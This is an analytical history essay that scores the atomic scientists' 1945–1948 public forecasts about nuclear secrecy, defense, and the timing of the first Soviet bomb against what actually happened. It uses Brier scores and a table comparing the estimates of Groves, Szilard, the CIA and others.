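# The track record of the atomic scientists' forecasts about the arms race and nuclear war

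## What the atomic scientists told the public, and how a warning can be scored

In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs built by the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime program. Within weeks, many of the project's scientists were preparing to tell the American public that other countries would build the bomb too, that no defense would stop it, and that nations would race to build up stockpiles. They would also argue that the only safe way out was to put atomic energy under an international authority. "Atomic scientists" here means the project's scientists who campaigned in public after August 1945, together with close allies such as Albert Einstein, who had not worked on the project.

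The atomic scientists' warnings are worth checking because the scientists knew the technology better than anyone else, and because enough time has passed to compare the warnings with what happened. But someone who knows how a bomb works does not necessarily know how governments will behave, and the scientists made claims about both, often together. A fair score depends on exactly what they claimed and what would have counted as being wrong.

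### The campaigners and their texts

An early version of the argument appears in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a secret memorandum that seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory finished on June 11, before the bombing of Hiroshima. They urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, but much of their reasoning concerned the years after the war. They argued that rivals would soon have the bomb, that science could promise no adequate protection against it, and that an arms race was certain to follow unless governments set up effective international control. They began by saying that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. In the later campaign, however, the movement's members claimed expert authority over the politics of the bomb as well as the physics, according to *The Natural Business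 of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), a history of the movement.

The Franck Report was secret when written, so it does not count as a public warning. It is useful for comparison because it records the argument scientists made to officials before they were trying to rouse the public.

After the bombings the scientists organized by laboratory. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago formed in September 1945 and began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December, according to the University of Chicago Library's *Guide to the Atomic Scientists of Chicago Records 1943-1955* (2007). The groups kept quiet in public for about two months at the War Department's request. According to Drueding, they began speaking out because of the May-Johnson bill of October 3, which they saw as handing atomic research to the military. By October 31 people from every major project laboratory had gathered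 in Washington and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. William Higinbotham, its first chairman, also wanted members from outside the Manhattan Project, so it grew into the Federation of American Scientists.

The scientists in the movement were mostly young, working scientists. Drueding counts six people aged thirty-five or older among the twenty-three delegates at the Federation's Washington office in November 1945. Laboratory leaders who already had influence with the government, among them J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, stayed out of the movement. It still had broad support. The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945) reported a plea from 515 scientists at Harvard and M.I.T. who had done war research on the bomb. They wanted the United States to start at once on world cooperation and the prevention of war, but did not try to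 outline a plan.

The movement's best-known text is *One World or None*, a 1946 paperback that cost one dollar and sold about 100,000 copies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None*. TIME's *Science* column reported seventeen contributors. Five were Nobel prizewinners, but the list also included generals and commentators. Oppenheimer wrote for it too, however distant he was from the movement.

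The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists followed in the spring of 1946, with Einstein as chairman and the chemist Harold Urey as vice-chairman. Its main job was to raise money for the other groups. It lasted until 1951 and left the most concise statement of what the movement believed.

### The six statements

On November 17, 1946, Einstein held a press conference in Princeton to open a campaign for $1,000,000. The money was to teach the public six "statements of fact", which Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) printed in full. In paraphrase:

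1. Countries can now make atomic bombs cheaply and in large numbers, and the bombs will become more destructive.
2. There is no military defense against them, and nobody should expect one.
3. Other nations can rediscover the secret American processes by themselves.
4. Preparing for atomic war is futile, and the attempt would ruin the social order.
5. If war breaks out, the combatants will use atomic bombs, and the bombs will surely destroy civilization.
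6. Nothing solves the problem except international control of atomic energy and, in the end, the elimination of war.

In a fundraising letter two months later, Einstein (1947) summarized the technical part as "there is no secret and there is no defense".

Some of these statements are not facts. A physicist or an engineer can know whether a factory can turn out bombs cheaply, but not whether civil defense would ruin American society, and statement 6 is a political recommendation. Critics at the time kept asking the scientists to confine themselves to established science, but Drueding finds the scientists "either unable or unwilling" to separate it from opinion. In later years, under political pressure, the movement did separate the two, and its internal memos told members to do so.

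The Committee's numbered statements form an argument, though their order obscures it. If other countries can rediscover the processes, the atomic monopoly (the period from July 1945 to August 1949 when only the United States had atomic bombs) was bound to end, and proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons, would follow to any state that wanted them. If bombs are cheap, those states will have many. If no defense works, many bombs mean many destroyed cities, and if preparation is also futile, no country can limit the damage. A war between such states would then ruin everybody in it, so the only option left is to prevent war.

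| Step in the argument | Committee's number | Kind of claim | What a judge must settle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can rediscover the processes | 3 | Foreign capability | Which countries, and how soon |
| Bombs are cheap, numerous and growing in power | 1 | Technical | Cheap compared with what |
| No military defense exists or will exist | 2 | Technical | What share of attacking bombs a defense must stop |
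| Preparedness is futile and ruinous | 4 | Political and social | Which measures, and how much ruin |
| War means atomic bombs and the end of civilization | 5 | Political as to use, technical as to effect | Which wars count, and what "destroy" means |
| Only international control and the end of war will do | 6 | Political | How long a peace without them would refute it |

Sometimes the campaigners made their own vague claims precise. *Atom Bombs Cheaper* (1946), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Grey River Argus, gives Urey's estimate that a bomb cost one to two million dollars, which made it cheaper than any other explosive for the destruction it caused. That figure gives "cheaply" a testable meaning. In *One World or None*, General Arnold, the wartime head of the American air forces, estimated that $200 million worth of atomic bombs could have done in one day all the damage that the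 Twentieth Air Force's B-29s did to Japan. At Urey's price, $200 million would buy between 100 and 200 bombs.

The Committee's last statement does not follow from the other five without the claim that war will break out, which the Committee never makes in the six statements. Statement 5 covers only what happens *if* war breaks out. Perhaps states with atomic bombs would leave one another alone. Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation, is the obvious candidate for a solution that needs neither international control nor the end of war.

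Other texts by the scientists supply the premise the Committee left unstated, that armed peace cannot last. Franck and colleagues rejected the idea that the United States could arm so heavily that nobody would dare attack it, because a rival afraid of being outgunned might feel an overwhelming temptation to strike first. Einstein went further in January 1946, saying that preventing war was "a virtual impossibility" while sovereign states kept their own armaments (quoted in Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*). The full argument therefore has six premises, the Committee's first five and this one, and it depends heavily on the sixth. That premise is a political claim, on which a physicist has no special authority.

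A listener could doubt the conclusion without rejecting any of the six premises. If he gave each a 90 percent chance of being true and treated them as independent, he would have put the chance that all six were true at about 53 percent (0.9 to the sixth power). The scientists could also have been right about every technical point and still wrong about the remedy.

The fourth step had changed since the war. In June 1945 Franck and colleagues thought that scattering cities and industry would be staggeringly difficult but would make an attack less tempting while bombs remained scarce, and they wanted experts to start studying it immediately. They called it the only effective alternative to international control that they knew of. By November 1946 the Committee had declared preparedness futile. Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped found the Committee, had also belonged to Franck's group. The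 change is defensible, since the Committee expected bombs to be plentiful, but it removed the one alternative that Franck's group had seen, which made it easier to write "only" in statement 6.

The remedy combines two proposals, one much more ambitious than the other. International control means placing the materials and plants needed for atomic bombs under an international authority with powers of inspection. This was a mainstream idea in 1946, and Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) worked out a version of it for the State Department in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. World government is the more ambitious proposal, in which states give up the power to make war to a common authority. Einstein had called for it as early as September 1945. In Statement 6, international control comes first and the elimination of war comes "ultimately", which seems hard to achieve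 without something close to a world government. A critic could therefore accept international control but think the elimination of war hopeless.

### What makes a warning scoreable

Scoring a forecast requires knowing the predicted event, its deadline, any conditions attached, and the probability the forecaster gave it. Public warnings rarely include all of these. TIME's *Atomic Age* (1947) describes good examples of incomplete warnings from the Emergency Committee's meeting in the summer of 1947.

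Urey predicted that the Soviet Union would have a stockpile of atomic bombs in eight years, or sooner with luck. This forecast has an event and a date, so anyone could have checked it in 1955, though people might have disagreed about how many bombs make a stockpile. He also believed that war would be inevitable once the Russians could make bombs. That forecast has a condition, and "inevitable" implies a probability close to 1, but without a date, he could always have said that the war was still to come. Einstein told the meeting that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of the people on earth. TIME remarked that this was "not scientifically checkable", which seems fair, because "might" doesn't specify a probability and the only real test would be an atomic war.

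Scoring a warning requires assigning a probability to words like "surely" and "inevitable". Reading them as 100 percent is harsh, because people use them loosely. Ninety-five percent is a charitable reading, though still a very strong claim.

Conditions are harder to score than dates. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if a stated condition holds, and it is void if the condition fails. Statement 5 is one, and the verdict on it depends on what the Committee meant by "war". If it meant any war in which one side had atomic bombs, then the Korean War met the condition in 1950, nobody used an atomic bomb there, and the statement is wrong. If it meant an all-out war between atomic powers, there has never been one, and the statement is void. Most readers in 1946, a year after the Second World War, probably pictured another world war, so the second reading is more natural.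 It also favors the Committee, because a void forecast doesn't count as a failure.

A forecast can also defeat itself by leading people to prevent what it predicts. If the warning has the form "unless you do this, that will happen" and people take the action, the forecast is void. But a flat prediction of disaster counts as wrong even if it led people to prevent the disaster. That is unfair to the forecaster, but the excuse is easy to abuse, since anyone whose predicted disaster didn't happen can say that the warning prevented it. The excuse should count only where there is evidence that particular people acted differently because of the warning.

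With that in place, five verdicts cover the cases:

- Right: the event came as the forecaster described it, within the stated time if there was one.
- Partly right: a substantial part of the claim came true and another part did not, or the event came but clearly missed its date.
- Wrong: any condition held, the time ran out, and the event did not come.
- Void: the condition failed, so the forecast never got its test.
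- Not scoreable: nobody can tell from the wording what would have counted as failure.

Even obscure forecasts can be scored. In the same column as Urey's price estimate, the Grey River Argus relayed a London report that military strategists expected no appreciable number of atomic weapons in Britain within five years. Britain did not test its first bomb until October 1952, almost six years later, so the forecast was right.

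### A worked example

The verdicts don't reflect how confident the forecaster was, which matters a lot for dire warnings. The usual way to account for confidence is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

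Two hypothetical forecasters, A and B, estimate the chance of war within ten years. A puts it at 95 percent and B at 20 percent. No war occurs in those ten years.

- A scores (0.95 − 0)² = 0.90.
- B scores (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04.

The decade of peace favors B over A by 16 to 1, because B had given peace an 80 percent chance and A had given it 5 percent (0.80 / 0.05 = 16). A reader who started out undecided between them should now put about 94 percent on B. Even someone who initially trusted A ten times as much as B should now lean toward B, by 16 to 10.

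If war had come, the evidence would have favored A by 0.95 / 0.20, or a little under 5 to 1. Because A was nearly certain of war, peace counted against A more than war would have counted in A's favor.

None of this shows that 20 percent was the correct figure. A forecaster C who said 1 percent would have a Brier score of 0.0001, better than B's, but the evidence would favor C over B by only 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. One peaceful decade is strong evidence against a forecast of near-certainty, but it barely helps to distinguish a 20 percent risk from a 1 percent risk, a difference that matters enormously for policy. If B meant 20 percent in every decade and C meant 1 percent, even eight peaceful decades in a row would favor C by only about 5.5 to 1, which is moderate evidence.

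A near miss is a crisis, accident or false alarm that could plausibly have led to nuclear use but did not. It doesn't change anyone's Brier score, because no war happened, but it can help show whether B or C was closer to the real danger, which the score leaves open. A peaceful decade full of near misses suggests that B was closer.

### Quotations and rivals

Most people know the atomic scientists through a few quotations, which are a biased sample of their forecasts. Journalists choose quotations for drama, and later writers choose them because they came true, look foolish or suit a cause. At the 1947 meeting, Urey offered a dated forecast and Einstein offered a number that could not be checked, and TIME took its headline, "Two-Thirds", from Einstein. *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021), an article by three physicists who campaign against nuclear weapons, quotes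 from the same text as Einstein's letter of January 1947. It includes the end of his sentence, on the need for the "aroused understanding" of the world's peoples, but omits the beginning, where he denied that there was a secret or a defense. That choice was reasonable for the article's purpose, but it left out the part that can be checked and therefore scored.

Quotations also matter because credibility, an audience's willingness to rely on what a forecaster says, probably depends more on the lines people remember than on any full count of hits and misses. So the count has to start from whole documents, including the dull claims.

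A forecaster's score should also be compared with those of others at the time. A's score of 0.90 is much worse than B's 0.04, but if every general and diplomat had also said 95 percent, A would have done no worse than they did. Likewise, a scientist who correctly predicted a Soviet bomb deserves more credit if officials denied that one was coming than if they agreed.

Where no rival forecaster left a numerical forecast, a crude base rate can be used for comparison. Two world wars began in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945, and at that steady rate the chance of another in any given decade is about 14 percent. Counting from 1914 instead puts the same two wars within 31 years and raises the chance to about 48 percent. Starting at the outbreak of a war inflates the figure, and starting just after Waterloo probably makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. Still, a person in 1946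 who knew no physics could have defended any figure in that range, and a scientist who said war was nearly certain was claiming to know a good deal more than that person.

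## The claim that there was no secret

Einstein's "there is no secret" was false if taken literally. When he wrote it in January 1947, the American government was holding back a great deal about the bomb and could prosecute anyone who gave it away. The scientists usually meant something more careful, which was that other countries could work out whatever the Americans were hiding, and fairly soon. Whether they were right depends on which secret one has in mind. "The secret of the atomic bomb" could refer to at least four things:

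- Feasibility, the bare fact that a bomb works and that a country can afford to build one.
- Nuclear physics, meaning how uranium and plutonium atoms split and how a chain reaction spreads through them.
- Engineering, which covers both the industrial processes that make the explosive material and the design of the bomb itself.
- Uranium, which is a raw material and not a piece of knowledge. A country that controlled all the ore could keep its monopoly even if everyone knew how to build a bomb.

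### What the scientists said nobody could keep

The Franck Report treated these questions separately and more carefully than the later slogan suggests. It called the fundamental physics common knowledge and judged that Soviet scientists could retrace the American work within a few years, however hard the United States tried to hide it. Hiding it would also get harder in peacetime, when the project's scientists would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems. The report conceded that even the British did not know some of the American engineering processes. On uranium, it pointed to old deposits in Czechoslovakia, outside Western control, and argued that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, was very unlikely to have no large reserves.

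In June 1945, it was still a secret that an atomic bomb was feasible, and Franck's group thought that secret might be worth keeping. They argued that if international control looked hopeless, the United States should put off revealing the bomb to anyone, so that other countries would enter the race reluctantly and without knowing that a bomb would work.

The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe made the claim more bluntly for the public in their chapter of *One World or None*. As TIME summarized it, almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years, and it would not need to steal anything because there was "no essential secret". According to the historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, they supported this by reviewing the incentives, scientific talent, technology and uranium of countries as different as Russia, Argentina and Switzerland. The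 word "essential" allows for secrets that would slow a country down without stopping it. The Emergency Committee's third statement, that other nations could rediscover the secret processes by themselves, is a claim about engineering, the part of the scientists' case that most needed proof.

### Feasibility and physics

The United States gave away the secret that an atomic bomb was feasible when it bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022), compares an early bomb program to an auction in which every bidder pays and the losers get nothing. The secret had been valuable because, until Hiroshima, other governments did not know whether a bomb would take a few factories or, as Niels Bohr had said in 1939, turning the whole United States into a factory. Stalin authorized a crash program immediately after the bombing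 and told Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, that he could have anything he asked for, according to The New York Review of Books.

The secret that a bomb could be built was leaking even before Hiroshima. Ord recounts that in 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known physicists' names had begun to disappear from the journals. So the atomic scientists' public claim that there was no secret was right about feasibility, though nobody could have disputed it by the time they made it.

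The physics is less clear-cut. Much of it was in print before the war. A French team had published measurements in April 1939 showing that a chain reaction was possible, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up its own uranium committee a year later. But Soviet physicists had wrongly concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which is extremely expensive, because they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and a moderator (a material that slows neutrons down). In Ord's account, they corrected this mistake only in 1943, when spies reported that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. Once they knew it was possible, they almost immediately found the right arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced out in a lattice.

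Soviet physicists had also missed plutonium, which reactors produce and which makes a good bomb. In 1940 an American team had published a paper in a leading physics journal on the element that decays into plutonium, but the Soviets seem to have read it only after spies told them about plutonium three years later. The Franck Report called Soviet experience "entirely sufficient" for retracing the American steps. That looks too confident about what Soviet physicists knew in 1943, although they might well have found these things for themselves later. In any case, the American government published much of the physics in August 1945.

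### The Smyth Report

On August 12, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army released an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who led the project, had commissioned it because he expected his scientists to disperse and talk. A public account would show them what they could discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing. According to Restricted Data, a blog by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, civilian scientists instead wanted Americans to know enough to act as citizens.

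Groves kept the technical details secret but let the general outline become public, including which methods of making explosive material had worked and roughly how. Some critics at the time thought the outline was more important to protect, since it might guide others, who would discover the details as they did the work.

The Smyth Report omitted much of the bomb work for security reasons, as Smyth warned readers in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the book edition. According to Restricted Data's *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), the censor allowed only basic nuclear physics from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, so the report left out ordnance, metallurgy and chemistry. The most important omission was implosion, the technique behind the Nagasaki bomb, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates.

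Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* argues that Smyth misled people by concentrating on the physicists, when the physics was relatively simple and the hard parts were chemistry, engineering, metallurgy and mining. Readers who thought the bomb was mostly physics, and who could buy the physics in a bookshop, would have found the claim that there was no secret more convincing than it deserved to be.

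The first printing of the Smyth Report, about 1,000 copies, contained a sentence saying that "poisoning", a build-up of fission products that suppresses the chain reaction, had nearly stopped the big American reactors. Someone cut the sentence from the Princeton University Press edition of September 1945. The Russian translation followed the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence word for word. The translators had evidently compared the two versions, and the deletion may have drawn their attention to the problem the Americans wanted to hide. Apart from this, Ord thinks the report gave the Soviets little that was new and mostly confirmed what their spies had told them.

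Implosion may not have been hard to think of. A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar and sonar during the war but not on the bomb, held seminars on the physics behind the Smyth Report and submitted a book manuscript in 1946. Security concerns delayed publication until 1948, and officials persuaded them to drop a discussion of implosion, according to an account in Princeton Alumni Weekly by the child of one of the physicists. The idea is far from a working design, but these outsiders were discussing one of the most sensitive American secrets within about a year of Hiroshima.

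### What the spies supplied

Soviet intelligence obtained much of what Smyth left out. Ord's chronology begins with a summary of the British government's secret study of the bomb, which the Soviets received in September 1941. Reports on reactors and plutonium followed in March 1943. In September 1945 David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, described the explosive lenses that focus the implosion and the initiator that starts the chain reaction. A month later Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, handed over a very detailed account of the whole implosion bomb. One Soviet estimate put the total material received at 10,000 typewritten pages.

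The list of spies is still changing. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported another, named Seborer. Ord includes a physicist code-named "Perseus", but the CIA's *Project SOLO and Seborers* concludes from decoded Soviet cables that Russian intelligence invented him.

The first Soviet bomb, which exploded on August 29, 1949, was nearly a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alex Wellerstein's Interview* (2013), Wellerstein explains that Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, wanted a copy because he knew the American design worked and feared what Stalin would do to him if his bomb failed. The two bombs were not identical, though, and Soviet engineers had to make every part themselves.

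Beria also made poor use of the intelligence he had. He suspected that the spies were double agents feeding him false information, and he didn't trust his own scientists either. His staff rewrote intelligence reports as the work of fictitious Soviet laboratories and asked the scientists for comments. Sometimes he assigned two teams to the same problem without telling either about the other. According to Wellerstein, the Soviets repeated all the American experiments, and only one or two scientists knew where the information came from.

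This helps explain why the participants' accounts are hard to reconcile. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design laboratory, denied that spies rather than physicists had made the bomb. *The Khariton version*, which he wrote with Smirnov, sets out his case. Mark Kramer of Harvard told reporters in 2019 that espionage had helped Soviet weapon scientists much more than they were willing to admit. Many of them may not have known about it. Kurchatov did know, and he told a Communist Party official that intelligence had provided "very important guidelines for our research".

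### How much time spying saved

The most common estimate is that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, gave that figure for Fuchs alone in a November 1950 interview, summarized in the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Ord gives the same range for Soviet spying as a whole. The Federation of American Scientists has cited estimates of about two years. The historian David Holloway believes that the stolen information saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Wellerstein isn't sure that it saved much time.

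The evidence for the two-year figure is weaker than it seems. Ord takes the figure from the historian Richard Rhodes, whose main reason is that the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943, when otherwise they would have learned about it from the Smyth Report in August 1945. That gave them a head start of 29 months. But in 1943 the Soviet program had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and it stayed at laboratory scale until the end of the war, so the head start probably brought the bomb forward by much less than 29 months.

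Help with the design could save only so much time too, because a bomb can't be built until both the design and the plutonium are ready. If spies cut the design work from five years to three, but the plutonium took four years to make, the bomb would be ready after four years instead of five, only one year sooner.

The Soviet test of September 24, 1951 gives a rough check. The bomb is usually regarded as the first native Soviet design, and at 38 kilotons it was nearly twice as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. It came 25 months after the copy, which fits the upper end of the estimates. But its designers had already exploded one implosion bomb and had the American information to build on, and an unsourced account on the website Weapons and Warfare describes their bomb as a much improved version of the Nagasaki one. Without that help they might have needed longer. On the other hand, they had spent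 years on the copy, and once it worked they had less reason to hurry. It seems reasonable to guess that without the spies the Soviets would have had a bomb between 1950 and 1952, though the evidence is too thin to rule out a later date.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, began an experiment that came closer to isolating the value of design secrets. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving documents. Livermore asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only open literature and the laboratory's computers. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The bomb had to have a "militarily significant" yield, enough to change a small country's foreign relations. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only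 in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression.

They knew a Hiroshima-type uranium bomb would be quicker to design but chose plutonium implosion, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965, and in April 1967, after three years of part-time work, they submitted the final version to a hypothetical test.

Whether the young physicists' bomb would have worked is disputed. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointed out that censors had removed the relevant parts of the report. The uncensored parts of an internal critique suggested that Livermore's own calculations disagreed with the physicists' numbers and that the physicists' confidence in the yield was unwarranted. The best evidence of success was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that a senior colleague, James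 Frank, had told him the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein suspected that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most.

The documents released since then suggest that the experiment succeeded. Frank introduced the official briefings by saying that it had, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. These are still insiders' judgments of a bomb that nobody built, but they were made at the time and are better evidence than one man's memory.

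The experiment supports the scientists' view that design secrets would not last, but it doesn't show that anyone could have designed a bomb in 1946. Asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not, since the participants were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could also draw on twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors that a designer in 1946 would have lacked.

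### Engineering and uranium

Gordin describes Groves as disagreeing with the physicists and believing that the real secret was industrial. The Manhattan Project's spending supports that view. By Ord's figures, about 80 percent of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the uranium and plutonium, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos. The three Livermore physicists could design a bomb, but they could not have made the plutonium for it on their own. Their report assumed a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, several hundred staff and 100 tons of uranium for fuel.

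Uranium was also a real obstacle. Groves had secretly bought up 97 percent of the world's known supply, which affected the forecasts, as the next section explains. According to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, Kurchatov wanted 200 tonnes of pure uranium metal for his reactors and started with 700 grams of powder. Wellerstein says that Soviet ore contained less than 1 percent uranium, compared with as much as 70 percent in the Congolese ore the Americans used. Kurchatov estimated that the German uranium Soviet troops captured brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. It may have saved as much time as all the spying did, going by the lower estimates for the spying.

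But none of this stopped the Soviet Union. As Franck's group had expected, uranium turned out to be much more common than people believed in 1945. Stalin could mine low-grade ore with forced labor, take factories from Central and Eastern Europe, and put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population. The bottlenecks delayed him and did much greater harm to his subjects.

Groves's objection is stronger against the claim that "almost any industrial nation" could do the same. Gordin notes that no later country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, although all of them knew that it was possible and could read the Smyth Report. If secrecy had been the main obstacle, they should have been quicker. The scientists were right that secrecy couldn't preserve the monopoly, but many people would have taken "no secret" to mean that the bomb was easy to build, which it wasn't.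 By the verdicts set out earlier, the rediscovery claim is right for a large and ruthless state, although the Soviet bomb is a poor test of it because spies helped the project. The claim is closer to partly right for smaller industrial countries, since money, plant and political will mattered more than Seitz and Bethe's conclusion suggests.

### From "no secret" to a stolen secret

British police arrested Fuchs in February 1950, a little over four months after President Truman announced the Soviet test. In 1951 an American court convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg of conspiring to commit espionage, and the government executed them in 1953. Julius had helped pass on information from Greenglass, his brother-in-law. Greenglass's information was real, but a month later Fuchs supplied a far more detailed account of the bomb, so the Rosenberg case probably mattered less to the Soviet program than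 it did to the public.

These cases were very awkward for people who had spent years saying that there was no secret, because a theft implies that there was something to steal. Dean said in his interview that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb and that Fuchs "knew all about it", which made the secret sound like something one man could carry off. This was a strong objection to the short slogan but not to the longer claim. Seitz and Bethe had never denied that the government was hiding information, and had said only that a country could build a bomb without it.

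Years later, Frank complained about the popular belief in a secret that "could be transmitted to another country on a few pieces of paper". He said blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would think it much harder to pass on real understanding. Beria's project supports his point, since it had thousands of pages and still had to redo the work.

Dean's own estimate also fits the scientists' forecast better than it fits the idea that spies stole the American monopoly. If Fuchs saved the Soviets one to two years, without him they would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. Seitz and Bethe's forecast of five years, counted from 1946, ran to 1951. The Soviet bomb did arrive about two years before their published date, and spying could account for most or all of the difference. Anyone who thought spies had brought the bomb forward by a decade or more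 had to be comparing its date with the much longer forecasts that Groves gave Congress.

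## Forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have the bomb

In the autumn of 1945 Groves gave three official audiences three different forecasts of a Soviet bomb, the last of which pointed to the 1960s. Scientists who had worked under him mostly said three to six years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and 23 days after Hiroshima, so the scientists were much closer. That doesn't prove they understood something Groves had missed, because two of the most eminent were badly wrong by 1948, and neither Groves nor the scientists seem to have allowed for Soviet spies.

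### The record

Gordin collected most of the American estimates, and other sources fill gaps in his list. TIME reported that Irving Langmuir, a Nobel prizewinning chemist at General Electric who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, thought the Russians might have the bomb in three years. The estimate from a conference on atomic energy in Denver in December 1945 was three to five years. Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, took part in the conference, according to a clipping beside Leviero's *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* in Szilard's papers. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces the agency's estimates, including the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which the CIA sent to President Truman in July 1948. *(W)Archives* (Houghton 2014) describes a magazine article that Groves published that summer.

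The table counts from the date of each forecast unless the forecaster gave another starting point, and it rounds errors to the nearest year.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Implied date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years after the first demonstration | August 1948 to August 1949 | Up to 1 year early |
| Groves, War Department | September 1945 | Five years with a major effort, seven to ten at a peacetime pace | 1950, or 1952 to 1955 | 1 year late, or 3 to 6 |
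| Groves, House | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950 to 1965 | 1 to 16 years late |
| Szilard, House | October 1945 | Six years | 1951 | 2 years late |
| Groves, Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Denver conference | December 1945 | Three to five years | December 1948 to December 1950 | None |
| Seitz and Bethe | 1946 | About five years | 1950 or 1951 | 1 or 2 years late |
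| Langmuir | 1946 | Three years | 1949 | None |
| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950 to 1953 | Up to 4 years late |
| CIA | December 1947 | "Almost certain" not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 | 1951 or later | At least 1 year late |
| Oppenheimer | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | None given | Test came 16 months later |
| Compton | May 1948 | At least four years, perhaps not before 1970 | 1952 to 1970 | 3 to 20 years late |
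| Groves, magazine | June 1948 | Not within ten years of Japan's surrender | 1955 or later | At least 6 years late |
| CIA | July and September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably | 1950 to 1953 | 1 to 4 years late |
| William Laurence, journalist | November 1948 | About four years | 1952 | 3 years late |

Gordin finds that even the lower estimates were too long. That is true of the physicists he quotes, but Langmuir and the Denver conference got the date right, and the later end of the Franck group's range was off by only 23 days. Scientists quoted in Time's *International* column gave "two to five years", which also covers the Soviet test if the years are counted from 1945, though a range that wide is more likely to be right.

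Laymen could do fairly well too. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a well-connected Republican leader on foreign policy, wrote in December 1945 that the Russians might need two years, and the next April that the secret would probably last no more than five. His first estimate was off by about as much as Szilard's, though too short rather than too long, and his second was right. The scientists' forecasts therefore look much better than Groves's but only slightly better than Vandenberg's.

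Groves overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb, but by less than was reported. TIME reported that he had told the Senate it would take 20 to 60 years, and Langmuir scoffed at him for it. According to the hearing record, which Gordin quotes, Groves said 15 to 20 years.

The forecasts got worse as the test approached. In 1945 and 1946 the scientists in the table were all within about two years of the right date. In 1948 nobody in the table expected a bomb before mid-1950. The CIA returned to the question regularly, and Steury judged that its projections became "more precise but less accurate". In December 1947 its analysts were "almost certain" that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb before 1951. If that means 95 percent, they gave a 5 percent chance to what happened, and their Brier score is (0.05 − 1)², or 0.90. The imaginary forecaster who was nearly sure of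 a war that didn't happen had the same score.

The agency last repeated its 1953 date on August 24, 1949, five days before the test. A few weeks later its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, said, "I don't think we were taken by surprise" (Burr, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*). He had told Truman that the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950.

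### Five years from when?

Seitz and Bethe's "five years" can be counted from either of two dates. Counted from Hiroshima, the five years ended in August 1950. The Soviet test came a year earlier, just over four years after Hiroshima, so the forecast was too long by about a quarter. Gordin counts from the publication of *One World or None* in early 1946, so that the five years end in 1951. The test came about three and a half years after publication, which makes the forecast too long by more than 40 percent.

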